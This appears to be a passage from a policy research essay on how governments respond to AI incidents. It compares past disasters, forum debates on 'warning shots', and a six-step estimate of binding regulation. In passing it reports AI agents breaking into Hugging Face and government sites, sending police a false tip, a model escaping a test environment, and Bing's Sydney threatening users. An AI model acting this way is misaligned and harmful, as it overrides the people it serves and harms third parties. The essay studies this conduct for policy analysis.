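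None of this produced a vote on final passage. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). As with mass shootings, bills were much easier to introduce than to pass. Lenhart (2026) argues in *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About* that congressional inquiries are weak partly because of a shortage of experts. Committees have little more than half as many staff as in the early 1990s, so they tend to produce letters and televised hearings rather than long investigations.

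The proposals became stricter. By 4 December, three serious bills proposed a new regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The paper describes the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, as the strongest. The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the regulator limit how fast a company's models improve. Most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after enactment.

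All of these bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes, and neither majority is large enough to override a veto. A law before 2029 will therefore almost certainly need some Republican votes and probably President Trump's signature.

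### The White House, regulators and courts

The Trump administration preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September the president and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord in which the companies promised internal controls and outside audits. In October federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of agents. A new White House task force then gave developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors.

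These measures may still affect what companies do, even though they are not binding rules in the sense used here. Hashim and colleagues think one of the December bills, which would require a licence to release an advanced model, would in effect write the administration's current practice into law. A company that fears an order like the one against Anthropic may already treat government approval as necessary.

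The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, used powers it already had. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in October the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security incidents and the companies' safeguards, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC can penalise a company for misleading its customers, but that is different from setting safety standards for AI.

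Criminal law is poorly suited to the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The main federal hacking statute requires prosecutors to prove that someone knowingly gained unauthorised access, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit said he would not bring a charge under current law. Another lawyer argued that after several such incidents, a company can no longer say it did not know what its agents might do.

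Civil lawsuits came sooner. On 29 September a non-profit group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, asked a California court to forbid OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. On 16 November the state of California also sued, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards. If either wins, a court could impose a binding restriction on OpenAI, but not on other companies, before Congress passes a law.

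### New laws that came after the breach

There was no new federal statute by 5 December, but California had enacted several AI laws since July. On 9 September Governor Newsom signed two that set up systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. Legislators had introduced both bills in 2025, well before the breach, so they should not be counted as a response to it. Newsom signed more than 30 other technology bills that month, so almost any incident in the summer of 2026 would have been followed by a California AI law.

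Other countries were still making proposals. In September, Australia's parliament received an AI Kill Switch and Data Centre Control Bill, and 20 governments and the European Union adopted a joint call for control of the most advanced models (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*). OpenAI's agents had also entered Australian government websites, so the bill may be as much a response to that as to the Hugging Face incident.

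### Four earlier incidents

The table compares the breach with four earlier incidents that drew wide attention. It lists the first bill that led to the law shown, although similar bills sometimes came earlier.

| Incident | First official action | First bill | Law signed | In force | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise robotaxi injury, 2 Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 (federal inquiry, then permit suspension) | Jan 2024 (California) | Sept 2024 | July 2026 | Tighter |
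| Deepfakes of schoolgirls, Oct 2023 | Autumn 2023 (local police) | June 2024 (Congress) | 19 May 2025 | At once (crimes), 19 May 2026 (removal duty) | Tighter |
| Chatbot-linked suicide, Feb 2024 | Dec 2024 (Texas inquiry) | Jan 2025 (California) | 13 Oct 2025 | 1 Jan 2026 | Tighter |
| Grok images, from late Dec 2025 | Early Jan 2026 (several countries) | Not needed in Britain | June 2025 (Britain) | 6 Feb 2026 | Tighter |
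| Hugging Face breach, 9–13 July 2026 | 31 July 2026 (House letter) | 23 July 2026 (Congress) | None by 5 Dec 2026 | – | Proposals mostly tighter |

**Cruise.** A human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, saying the company had misrepresented safety information. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The state law in the table, which lets police issue notices when driverless cars break traffic rules, was a response to a broader set of complaints. It affected Cruise much less than the permit suspension did.

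**Deepfakes.** Girls at high schools in Texas and New Jersey discovered that classmates had used AI to make fake nude pictures of them. One of the Texas victims, Elliston Berry, took her case to Senator Ted Cruz, who introduced the Take It Down Act with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The Senate passed it in December 2024, too late for the House to act before that Congress ended, so the sponsors had to reintroduce it. The House approved it 409 to 2 in April 2025, and President Trump signed it about 19 months after the incidents. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images, real or fake, without consent, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Civil liberties groups warned that people could use removal requests to suppress lawful speech.

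**Companion chatbots.** Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot on the platform Character.AI. His death became widely known only when his mother sued the company in October 2024. California enacted a companion chatbot law almost 20 months after the death but less than 12 months after the lawsuit. It requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide, and it lets people sue if violations harm them. New York had passed a similar law in May 2025.

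Newsom signed the California law in October 2025 and vetoed a stricter bill on the same day. The vetoed bill would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the companies could show that the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms. In September 2026 he signed another law, named after Adam Raine, a California teenager whose parents had sued OpenAI over his suicide. That law requires parental controls and outside audits of child safety. So far, California has strengthened its rules on these chatbots.

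**Grok.** Users of the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of women and children into sexualised images. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January 2026. Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation the next day, and the European Commission opened one two weeks later. Britain's Parliament had passed a law in June 2025 that made it a crime to create intimate images of adults without consent, but the government did not bring that provision into force until 6 February 2026. Because Parliament had already passed the law, the government could act even faster than it could have with a draft bill.

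### Why some incidents led to laws

The deepfake and chatbot laws responded to harm to children whom legislators could name and whose photographs they could show at a hearing. The children's families also kept campaigning after the first news stories, as the relatives of air crash victims did. The victim of the breach was a company, Hugging Face, and its chief executive publicly excused the company that attacked it. Coxon's resignation may have moved some senators more than the breach did because it gave them a person to point to and a warning to quote.

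Sympathetic victims don't guarantee that a bill will pass, though. A bipartisan bill on children's online safety has stalled repeatedly (Associated Press, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, ABC News, 2026). That bill would impose broad duties on how platforms treat children, whereas the Take It Down Act deals with one kind of image. Newsom's choice between the two chatbot bills also suggests that narrow bills are more likely to become law. They give fewer companies a reason to fight them and are easier for legislators to understand.

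The remedies proposed after the Hugging Face breach are broader. A power to shut down or license the most capable models would affect some of the world's most valuable companies. Anthropic circulated a draft bill in October. It would have overridden some state laws and let the government ask a court to block a model only if the model created an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Safety advocates objected that the bill could make it even harder to block a model, and Anthropic said it would revise the draft. A law based on the original version could count as a response to the breach while loosening control of AI in some states.

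Party politics could help or hinder AI regulation. The Take It Down Act had the support of Melania Trump and leading Democrats, and few politicians wanted to defend sexual images of teenagers. The kill switch, Gottheimer–Lawler and Hawley–Murphy bills all have sponsors from both parties. But Trump dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax" in September and blamed Democrats for rising concern about AI. If Republican voters come to see regulation as a Democratic cause, another accident might persuade fewer of their representatives to support it.

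California's law on the most advanced AI models shows that governments don't always need a disaster before they regulate AI. The law, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. It followed his veto of a stricter bill and the expert report by Bommasani and colleagues. Preparation and compromise seem to explain the law better than any single event.

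### What so few cases can support

The Cruise injury, the school deepfakes and the chatbot suicide were each followed by a related law within two years. Even if only half of all such incidents led to a law, there would be a one-in-eight chance that three chosen at random all did. These three are also subject to selection bias. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, lists more than a thousand incidents, most of them known to few legislators.

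An Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in March 2018, making her the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests within days, but Congress had still not passed a national law on self-driving cars when the Cruise taxi injured the woman in San Francisco more than five years later. If only federal laws count as successes, adding Herzberg's death to the sample lowers the success rate, but the Cruise and chatbot cases also become failures because their laws came from California.

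The Hugging Face breach is a censored case, meaning that it is too early to know whether a new law will follow. With a two-year limit, it will remain censored until July 2028. The Grok scandal is also censored for any country that hasn't yet passed a new law in response. The early record suggests that officials with existing powers can act within weeks, as the robotaxi suspension and the blocks on Grok showed. It also suggests that the laws that pass take about as long as those that followed older disasters.

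Researchers could not tell from a law passed in 2027 or 2028 how much the breach mattered, because other incidents came to light soon after it. In the three months after the breach, AI companies disclosed that their agents had entered American government websites, tried to apply for visas and sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a murder. If one federal law followed, the breach and all of these incidents would count as events that led to a law, just as the 20 coal mine disasters of 1909 did when the Bureau of Mines was created. Researchers would do better to treat the whole series as one case than as several independent confirmations that AI incidents lead to laws.

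## Arguments over whether AI will follow the historical pattern

People who work on AI risk were arguing about how governments would respond to an AI disaster years before the Hugging Face breach. In 2022 several of them argued that governments had lost interest in preventing the next pandemic even after COVID-19 killed millions of people, and would presumably treat an AI disaster the same way.

### Why a disaster might stop AI research

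*Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a LessWrong forum post by the pseudonymous writer lc (2022), replied that COVID-19 was the wrong comparison. Most people see a pandemic as a natural event, but after an AI disaster they could blame a company, as they did after Three Mile Island. If the media could blame one large technology company for millions of deaths, lc expected a near shutdown of AI research. The reaction would resemble the response to the September 11 attacks, which was enormous and partly aimed at the wrong country.

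Having a company to blame isn't enough to produce a law. American coal mine disasters seldom led to major federal laws, even though there were mine owners to blame. Three Mile Island is also a weaker example than lc thought, because reactor orders had collapsed before the accident. The stricter rules that followed came from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose licence every reactor needed. American law does not yet require a licence to develop or release an AI model.

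A commenter called Bucky, replying to lc, noted that a country can prevent nuclear meltdowns on its own territory without other countries' help, but can't do the same for pandemics. Bucky also thought it easier to pass a law limiting an industry's growth than to spend public money preparing for a disaster. AI is like pandemics in that one country can't prevent a disaster alone, and like nuclear power in that governments can act by limiting an industry's growth. Bucky expected a large AI disaster to bring strong regulation, but feared that small ones were more likely and wouldn't lead to it.

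Some optimists think governments may act without any disaster. They argue that politicians could wait for the next mine explosion or oil spill because it was unlikely to kill them, whereas advanced AI might kill everyone, so leaders who believed this would treat it like the threat of war. They also note that governments understood how destructive nuclear weapons would be before anyone had detonated one. But the United States and the Soviet Union both built the bomb with that understanding, and they accumulated thousands of weapons after failing to agree on terms for the complete nuclear disarmament both said they wanted. Fear for their own safety could equally push leaders to try to get powerful AI first.

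*AI populism's warning shots* reports that in 2026 AI was gaining importance among American voters faster than any other issue. Some of the public anger is about data centres. After an Indiana councillor approved one, someone fired 13 shots at his home and left a note opposing data centres. Public concern makes some AI legislation more likely, but it might restrict where companies build data centres rather than what AI systems they develop.

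### Crises and international agreements

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) make a more limited case for optimism in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the British think tank Chatham House. They do not want a crisis, but they think rapid progress on international AI rules may be politically possible only during one.

Three earlier crises drew different responses from governments. After the financial crisis of 2008, governments tightened banking rules and created the Financial Stability Board to coordinate them. In May 2017 a malicious program called WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in a day and disrupted British hospitals. Britain centralised its response to cyberattacks, but hardly any international rules followed. COVID-19 did far more harm but led to few lasting international rules or institutions.

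Chatham House argues that the response was stronger in 2008 because the crisis hurt all the major economies, people broadly agreed on its cause, suitable institutions already existed, and a few officials had the authority to act quickly. With only three cases, nobody can tell which of these conditions mattered most. The paper also describes the 2008 reforms as a success, although Congress began to loosen the main American one within eight years.

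Chatham House's practical advice, to draft international agreements before a crisis, has better support. It cites the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which limits a group of gases used in refrigeration. An American-led draft had been ready years before other governments were willing to adopt it. Edward Curtis's plan for an aviation agency, already written, helped Congress in the same way in 1958.

Another comparison, covering Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and recent pandemics, identifies five conditions that favour an international agreement:

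- an existing institution with technical expertise and the standing to bring governments together
- a clear cause
- harm that crosses borders
- governments whose interests are aligned
- a solution that is ready to use

The 2003 SARS outbreak led governments to strengthen international health rules, but the 2014 Ebola epidemic led to no new binding agreement. Governments did adopt a pandemic treaty after COVID-19. It took more than three years to negotiate, has no direct means of enforcement and does not include the United States.

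This comparison uses a selection of well-known cases that people often cite in debates about AI, so it can't show how often crises lead to agreements, even though some of the cases are failures. It is meant as a rough map rather than a predictive model. AI does poorly on at least two of the five conditions: no international body has the standing on AI that the International Atomic Energy Agency had on reactors in 1986, and the leading countries are competing with one another.

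### Why people might not recognise a warning

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think an accident will change public opinion only if people can quickly see that it confirms a danger they had already heard about, and know what to do next. One of them imagines an AI system that controls intensive care equipment and kills several thousand patients across many hospitals. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have accepted another explanation or lost interest.

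History supports this argument more for specialists and legislators than for the general public. Few Americans had heard of thalidomide three months before Congress passed the 1962 drug law, but Senator Kefauver already had a bill. Educating the public may help, but a small group with a proposal has sometimes been enough to get a law passed.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, objects to the idea of a warning shot. A warning shot is a conclusion that someone draws from an event, so people who promise to worry once they see one have not said what would convince them. Gwern's example is Sydney, a persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. Sydney threatened users but could not carry out its threats, so people made jokes about it and Microsoft treated it as a bug to fix. Gwern expects AI systems' early attempts to deceive people to look just as clumsy,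 and expects each harmless failure to make the next one less alarming.

Dillon and Tinsley's experiments support this argument, as does the way space shuttle managers got used to falling foam. But Gwern defines a warning shot as an event in which nothing bad happens, so the argument doesn't apply to an accident with victims. Some near misses, including the laboratory lapses of 2014, have also produced a strong response.

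AI incidents since late 2025 give some support to both views. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, a blog post from August 2026, describes several that officials mostly ignored. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its model to automate 80% to 90% of the work in several attacks. Over the following months, an attacker used AI to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed, deep in a 244-page document, that a model had broken out of a test environment. The Hugging Face breach got far more attention. For example, fifteen Republican state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the incident.

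The post suggests that officials noticed the breach partly because the companies involved publicly stressed its importance. Although the earlier incidents failed to get officials' attention, they may also have made the breach harder to dismiss, as Kingdon would expect. A single case can't settle which explanation is right, but it shows that officials who ignore one near miss may still react to a later one.

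### A checklist applied to three kinds of event

Researchers who want to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, have listed what an effective warning shot would need. It must be likely to happen and come early enough for governments to act. It must also be vivid, sudden and surprising, and people must blame it on AI and turn against AI development as a result. Someone must also have a suitable policy ready, though this depends on advocates rather than on the event. The table compares three kinds of event on the five criteria about public reaction.

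| Criterion | Pandemic started with AI's help | Military use of AI | AI cyberattack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid | Yes | Armed robots are, but much else is secret | Yes, if it disrupts daily life |
| Sudden | Yes | Mostly not, because armies adopt AI gradually | Doubtful, if attacks slowly get worse |
| Surprising | Yes | Doubtful | Only if unusually severe |
| People blame AI | Hard to prove | They may blame weapons makers or the police | Often possible |
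| People turn against AI | Doubtful, because AI could help fight the disease | Unlikely, because armies benefit | Doubtful, because AI also helps defenders |

A pandemic would probably do the most harm, but investigators would have to show both that someone had made the pathogen and that AI had helped. An AI company's records might contain the evidence, if it had kept them and was willing to share them. A severe pandemic could also leave governments too busy to regulate AI while companies continued to develop it.

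Military use of AI is already widespread and has not caused much alarm. About 80,000 American personnel use Maven, which helps the armed forces find targets. Ukraine's General Staff says robots have cut casualties among its soldiers by up to 30%, which makes other armies want them too.

The inconvenience a cyberattack causes seems to matter more than its technical sophistication. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company stopped pumping, and drivers queued for petrol. A more sophisticated attack in 2015 cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but few people outside the security field remember it. Even the victim of an AI attack may not want new rules. *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face’s CEO Says We Doesn’t Need* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Hugging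 Face's chief executive thought existing hacking laws were probably sufficient.

The checklist is too strict as a list of requirements for any new law. Congress passed laws after a coal mine exploded in 2006, though nobody was surprised that one could, and after the thalidomide disaster, though its victims did not turn the public against medicine. Those laws made the industries safer and let them continue. The researchers, however, want governments to stop an industry's most valuable work, and they may well be right that this requires public hostility.

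### Five ways AI may differ from earlier hazards

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons. Hatz concludes that such comparisons can be useful even when the technologies differ greatly, for example as warnings about policies that failed. Applying a historical response rate to AI is riskier, because a single difference could make the rate much too high or too low.

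Fast progress in AI doesn't necessarily make a new law less likely, but it makes the law less likely to take effect in time. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this worry. The writer used to trust society to react within five to ten years. After the Hugging Face breach, the writer began to take seriously the possibility that only six months to two years remained, and feared that new laws would come far too late. Of the ten American laws whose dates were compared earlier, only three passed within a year of the relevant disaster. Fast progress also makes the powers that officials already hold more valuable.

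A disaster is less likely to lead to a law when people dispute its cause. Another commenter on lc's post, Donald Hobson, imagined a nuclear warhead exploding in a city. In his scenario, some experts blame an AI system, others blame human hackers or terrorists, and a year later the public still doesn't know what to think. COVID-19 is a real example. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that scientists could not rule out a laboratory leak, yet governments did not agree on a worldwide ban on experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Such disputes matter less when a regulator can treat the symptoms, as the Securities and Exchange Commission did after the Flash Crash.

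**Military and economic value.** A third commenter on the post, burmesetheater, noted that restrictions on nuclear power left nuclear weapons largely untouched. After an AI disaster, governments might similarly restrict public access to AI while letting military projects and large laboratories continue. The United States recently loosened reactor licensing, which also suggests that rules weaken when a technology becomes more valuable. AI's value therefore makes broad limits less likely, and makes any limits less likely to last.

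International rivalry makes costly restrictions on AI less likely. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who favours AI regulation, still says that America needs to win the AI race, according to the commentator Zvi in *AI #179 Part 2*. Secretary of State Marco Rubio reportedly told American diplomats to play down talk of a "kill switch" a day before two members of Congress introduced a bill to require one. Rivalry is probably less of an obstacle to agreements to share information, such as the treaty on reporting nuclear accidents that followed Chernobyl.

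**Early expert warnings.** Experts have warned about AI unusually early. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote of an "open secret" among AI developers about incidents like the Hugging Face breach. Because of the early warnings, many proposals already exist, which raises the chance that a law will follow an accident. Warnings alone do much less, as the histories of lead and tobacco show, and they may also mislead. The law professor Kate Klonick argued in Lawfare that AI companies' warnings about danger also advertise how powerful their products are. Legislators who focus on that power may overlook ordinary security failures.

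### What the two sides disagree about

Optimists and sceptics often answer different questions. Rob Bensinger wrote in a reply to lc that a warning shot could plausibly delay human-level AI or bring it closer, but would not make a civilisation that was badly mishandling AI handle it well. lc agreed, despite expecting severe restrictions on research. They could both be right, because a government can react strongly and still leave the main danger in place.

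People disagree more about whether a suitable accident will happen at all. If Anyone Builds It argues that a superintelligent system would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop, so any survivable disaster would come from a weaker system. Governments might then deal with that system's faults and miss the greater danger. People who expect useful warnings reply that AI systems are very good at some tasks and poor at others, so one might try something dangerous before it was able to succeed. The Hugging Face breach supports this reply, since the agents were skilled enough to break in but not to avoid discovery. However, the breach can't show that a much more capable system would fail as visibly.

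People also disagree about whether anyone would know what to fix after an AI accident. After a fire killed three astronauts in the Apollo 1 spacecraft in 1967, NASA's engineers identified its probable causes and redesigned the cabin. If Anyone Builds It contrasts this with AI developers, who usually retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what produced it. If that remains true, a government could pass a strict law soon after an accident and order companies to stop, but it would not know what design changes to require.

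## Turning the historical record into estimates for AI

The assumption that governments will respond to an AI accident combines six predictions. A visible accident has to happen before an irreversible one, and people have to attribute it to AI. A government has to adopt a binding rule within a given time, and the rule has to take effect before the danger arrives. It also has to cover the activity that is actually dangerous and still be in force at its original strength. A forecaster can estimate the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the six probabilities.

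The answer depends heavily on how much time governments have, so it helps to calculate it for two cases. AI systems capable of an irreversible catastrophe appear two years after the first serious accident in one case and fifteen years after it in the other.

### Choosing a reference class

History is most useful for estimating whether a binding rule will follow a focusing event. The largest reference class, all disasters, gives a misleading estimate. About three quarters of the countries that Nohrstedt and colleagues studied reported better disaster policy, but a country can rate its own policy as improved without adopting a binding rule. Countries with worse disasters also did not improve more than the others.

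Accidents involving technology are a closer match to AI, and there is a full count of them for American coal mining. Failures of automated systems and AI incidents are closer still, but only a few are well documented, and most of those are famous. The table uses two trading failures, the Flash Crash and Knight Capital, and four AI incidents: Elaine Herzberg's death, the Cruise injury, the school deepfakes and the chatbot-linked suicide. A federal law counts only if Congress wrote it mainly to control the hazard.

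| Reference class | Federal law within two years | Any binding rule within two years | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal mine disasters, 1970–2010 | 4 of 21 | At least 4 of 21 | 0.3 |
| Automated trading failures | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0.5 |
| AI incidents | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 1 |

The weights are a judgement about how relevant each case is to AI. A weight of 0.3 means that ten coal disasters count as much as three AI incidents. For federal laws, the weighted share is (0.3 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 + 1 × 1) ÷ (0.3 × 21 + 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 4), or 19%. For any binding rule, it is 42%.

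Giving coal disasters full weight leaves the share for federal laws at 19% and lowers the share for any binding rule to 29%. Halving the weight of the AI incidents instead, because people chose them for their fame, lowers the share for any binding rule to 34%. The definition of a rule therefore matters at least as much as the weights. A forecaster who thinks only a national law could control advanced AI should start near 19%, and one who thinks a Californian law or an agency's order would be enough can start higher. A reasonable middle value is 30%.

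Adding one more case would not change the estimate much. If Congress passes no law on AI agents by July 2028, two years after the Hugging Face breach, the weighted share for federal laws falls from 19% to 18%. If it does pass one, the share rises to 26%.

There is much less evidence about fifteen-year periods. Congress passed one of the main federal mining laws within fifteen years after 9 of the 21 coal disasters, or 43%. But a date picked at random between 1970 and 2010 had a 56% chance of being followed by such a law within fifteen years. Over a period that long, the figure mostly measures how often Congress passes mining laws and gives almost no evidence about the effect of a disaster. For AI, 70% seems a fair middle value, because legislators are already working on dozens of bills. This is a judgement, and many of the laws it covers would pass without an accident.

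### Values for the six steps

| Step | Two years: low, middle, high | Fifteen years: low, middle, high | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A visible, survivable accident comes first | 40%, 70%, 90% | 40%, 70%, 90% | Judgement |
| People attribute it to AI | 50%, 75%, 95% | 50%, 75%, 95% | Judgement |
| A binding rule follows within the period | 10%, 30%, 60% | 40%, 70%, 95% | Past cases for the two-year middle value, otherwise mostly judgement |
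| The rule takes effect in time | 30%, 55%, 80% | 80%, 90%, 98% | Dated American laws for the middle values |
| It covers the dangerous activity | 10%, 30%, 60% | 10%, 30%, 60% | Judgement |
| It is still in force at its original strength | 85%, 95%, 99% | 30%, 60%, 85% | Records of federal programmes, adjusted by judgement |
| **All six** | **0.05%, 2.5%, 24%** | **0.2%, 6%, 41%** | Product |

We can't estimate from the historical record how likely a survivable accident is to come first, because there has never been an unsurvivable one. The table uses the same values for both periods to isolate the effect of time, though a forecaster might well think fifteen years' warning is less likely than two. People's willingness to blame AI depends on the kind of accident. OpenAI admitted within days that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came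 from.

The values for whether a law takes effect in time come from the ten American laws whose dates were compared earlier. Presidents signed seven of them within two years of the disaster, and four of those seven also had a main requirement in force by then. One of the four, the law that followed the Scotia mine explosions, only just met the two-year limit. Nine of the ten had a main requirement in force within fifteen years, and the exception was the double-hull rule for oil tankers.

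Whether a rule would cover the dangerous activity is the hardest step to estimate from history. The chemical plant rule that followed the explosion in West, Texas, did not cover the fertiliser that exploded, and the AI Kill Switch Act might not apply to the breach that gave it publicity. Governments can also loosen rules after a disaster, as Luca and colleagues found Republican legislatures did with gun laws after mass shootings. But the 2006 mining law closely addressed what had gone wrong at Sago. The middle value of 30% is a guess, and raising it to 60% would double the final estimate.

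The best figures on durability are for federal spending programmes, which in their first decade had a 4% to 5% chance each year of ending or changing substantially. At that rate, about half would survive fifteen years without substantial change. Some of the changes were probably improvements, so 60% seems a reasonable estimate of durability over fifteen years.

With the middle values, the chance that an accident leads to a working rule in time is 2.5% for the two-year period and 6% for the fifteen-year period. The forecaster in the invented example at the start cut her estimate of catastrophe from 20% to 10% because she gave such a response a 50% chance. With these chances, she would cut it only to 19.5% or 18.8%. Even the high fifteen-year value, 41%, would not justify halving her estimate.

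The lowest and highest totals exaggerate the uncertainty. If each low value has a one-in-ten chance of being right and the steps are unrelated, the chance that all six low values are right is one in a million. Changing one step at a time is more informative because it shows which changes matter.

Splitting a prediction into many steps can also make the outcome look less likely than it is. People tend to set each probability too low, forget that the later probabilities assume the earlier steps have gone well, and leave out other routes to the same result. Other routes are important here because California passed its law on the most advanced AI models without a disaster to prompt it, and companies can change their practices without a new rule. The 2.5% and 6% cover only protection that comes from a new binding rule after an accident, so a forecaster has to add the other routes separately.

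### When delay matters most

The chance that a government adopts a rule and the rule takes effect in time is about 17% (30% × 55%) over two years and 63% over fifteen, nearly four times as high. The final estimate only slightly more than doubles, because a rule that has to last fifteen years has more time to weaken.

A forecaster who expects dangerous systems within two years of an accident should therefore pay most attention to powers that officials already hold. Suppose a government could already order AI companies to stop, as the Federal Aviation Administration could ground the 737 MAX. Suppose also an 80% chance that it would use this power after an accident and a 95% chance that the order would take effect in time. If the other middle values stay the same, the two-year estimate rises from 2.5% to 11%.

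The same power raises the fifteen-year estimate only from 6% to 7%, because Congress would probably have had time to pass a law anyway. Over that period, the estimate depends mainly on whether the rule covers the right activity and whether it lasts. For someone who expects slow progress in AI, how fast legislators act therefore matters less than what they write and who will defend it ten years later.

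### Linked steps and repeated accidents

Multiplying the average probability of each step gives the wrong answer if the steps tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose half of all serious AI accidents are clear-cut and half are murky. After a clear-cut accident, there is a 95% chance that people blame AI, a 50% chance that a rule follows within two years and a 50% chance that the rule covers the dangerous activity. After a murky one, the chances are 55%, 10% and 10%.

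The averages are 75%, 30% and 30%, the same as the middle values in the table. Multiplying them would give a 7% chance of all three. But the chance of all three is 24% after a clear-cut accident and less than 1% after a murky one, so the overall chance is 12%. Using 12% instead of 7% raises the two-year estimate from 2.5% to 4.4%.

Some links lower the estimate. Narrow rules are easier to pass, as Governor Newsom's choice between two chatbot bills suggests, so rules passed within two years may be the least likely to restrict the most dangerous systems. If 15% of these quick rules cover the dangerous activity, instead of 30%, the original two-year estimate falls to 1.2%.

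There may also be more than one accident. With the fifteen-year middle values, an accident that people blame on AI has an 11% chance of leading to a working rule. If each accident has the same independent chance, three accidents raise the total to 30% and ten raise it to 70%. These totals are too high, since later accidents leave less time to act.

Each accident probably isn't an independent chance to pass a law, either, because the same legislators and companies respond each time. Suppose there is a 50% chance that politics rules out an effective law however many accidents happen, and otherwise each accident has a 23% chance of producing one. The chance of an effective law after a single accident is still 11%, but after ten accidents it is now only 46%. The coal record has examples of both patterns. Five disasters in 14 months led to no federal law in the early 1980s, while three accidents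 in 2006 led to one within six months.

### How published forecasts compare

In his report on power-seeking AI, Carlsmith estimates that once such systems have caused more than $1 trillion in damage, there is a 40% chance that the problem grows until humanity permanently loses control, and a 60% chance that people prevent this. By comparison, after an accident that people blame on AI, the table's middle values give an 11% chance of a working rule over fifteen years, and the high values give 47%.

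The two figures don't directly conflict, because Carlsmith's covers every way of stopping the problem, including companies switching off their own systems, and $1 trillion is far more damage than any accident in the coal or AI records caused. But a reader who thinks people would mainly rely on new laws should probably lower Carlsmith's 60%. Lowering it to 20% would raise his original estimate of the chance of catastrophe from about 5% to about 10%.

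Participants in the 2023 Metaculus workshop gave a 30% chance to American limits on computing power after a moderate catastrophe, which is also higher than the table suggests. The table's middle values imply only a 9% chance of a rule within two years that also covers the dangerous activity. The workshop's question assumed that a senior official had already expressed concern, which justifies a higher number. Participants also thought a catastrophe would triple the chance of restrictions, while a coal disaster at most roughly doubled the chance of a law.

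The sceptics and worried experts who debated AI risk for eight weeks also forecast regulation. The median worried expert gave an 80% chance that the United States would require testing of AI systems before release by 2030, and the median sceptic gave 10%. Neither group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe depended on whether this requirement was adopted. The worried experts therefore expected a binding rule but did not expect it to help much, which is a good reason to estimate the chance of a rule separately from its effect. Participants spent no more than ten minutes on this question.

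They spent longer, about an hour, on a broader package of twelve proposed AI policies. The median worried expert put the chance at 36% that the United States would adopt at least five of them by the end of 2030. The group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 18% if this happened and 28% if it did not. These figures don't measure how much the policies themselves would help, because a government that adopts them might differ in other ways or might be reacting to alarming events.

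The same participants considered two AI disasters within three years of each other. The first would kill at least 10,000 people or do at least $1 billion in damage, and the second would kill at least 100,000 or do at least $10 billion in damage. In their quick forecasts, the worried experts' median estimate of catastrophe was 37% if this happened and 23% if it did not. In the longer exercise, the estimates were 17% and 23%. On reflection, they may have given more weight to the reaction to such disasters. With only 11 people in the group, the reversal could also be due to chance. The sceptics became more worried in both versions. Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues (2024), in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, report that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would shift the sceptics' views more than theoretical arguments did.

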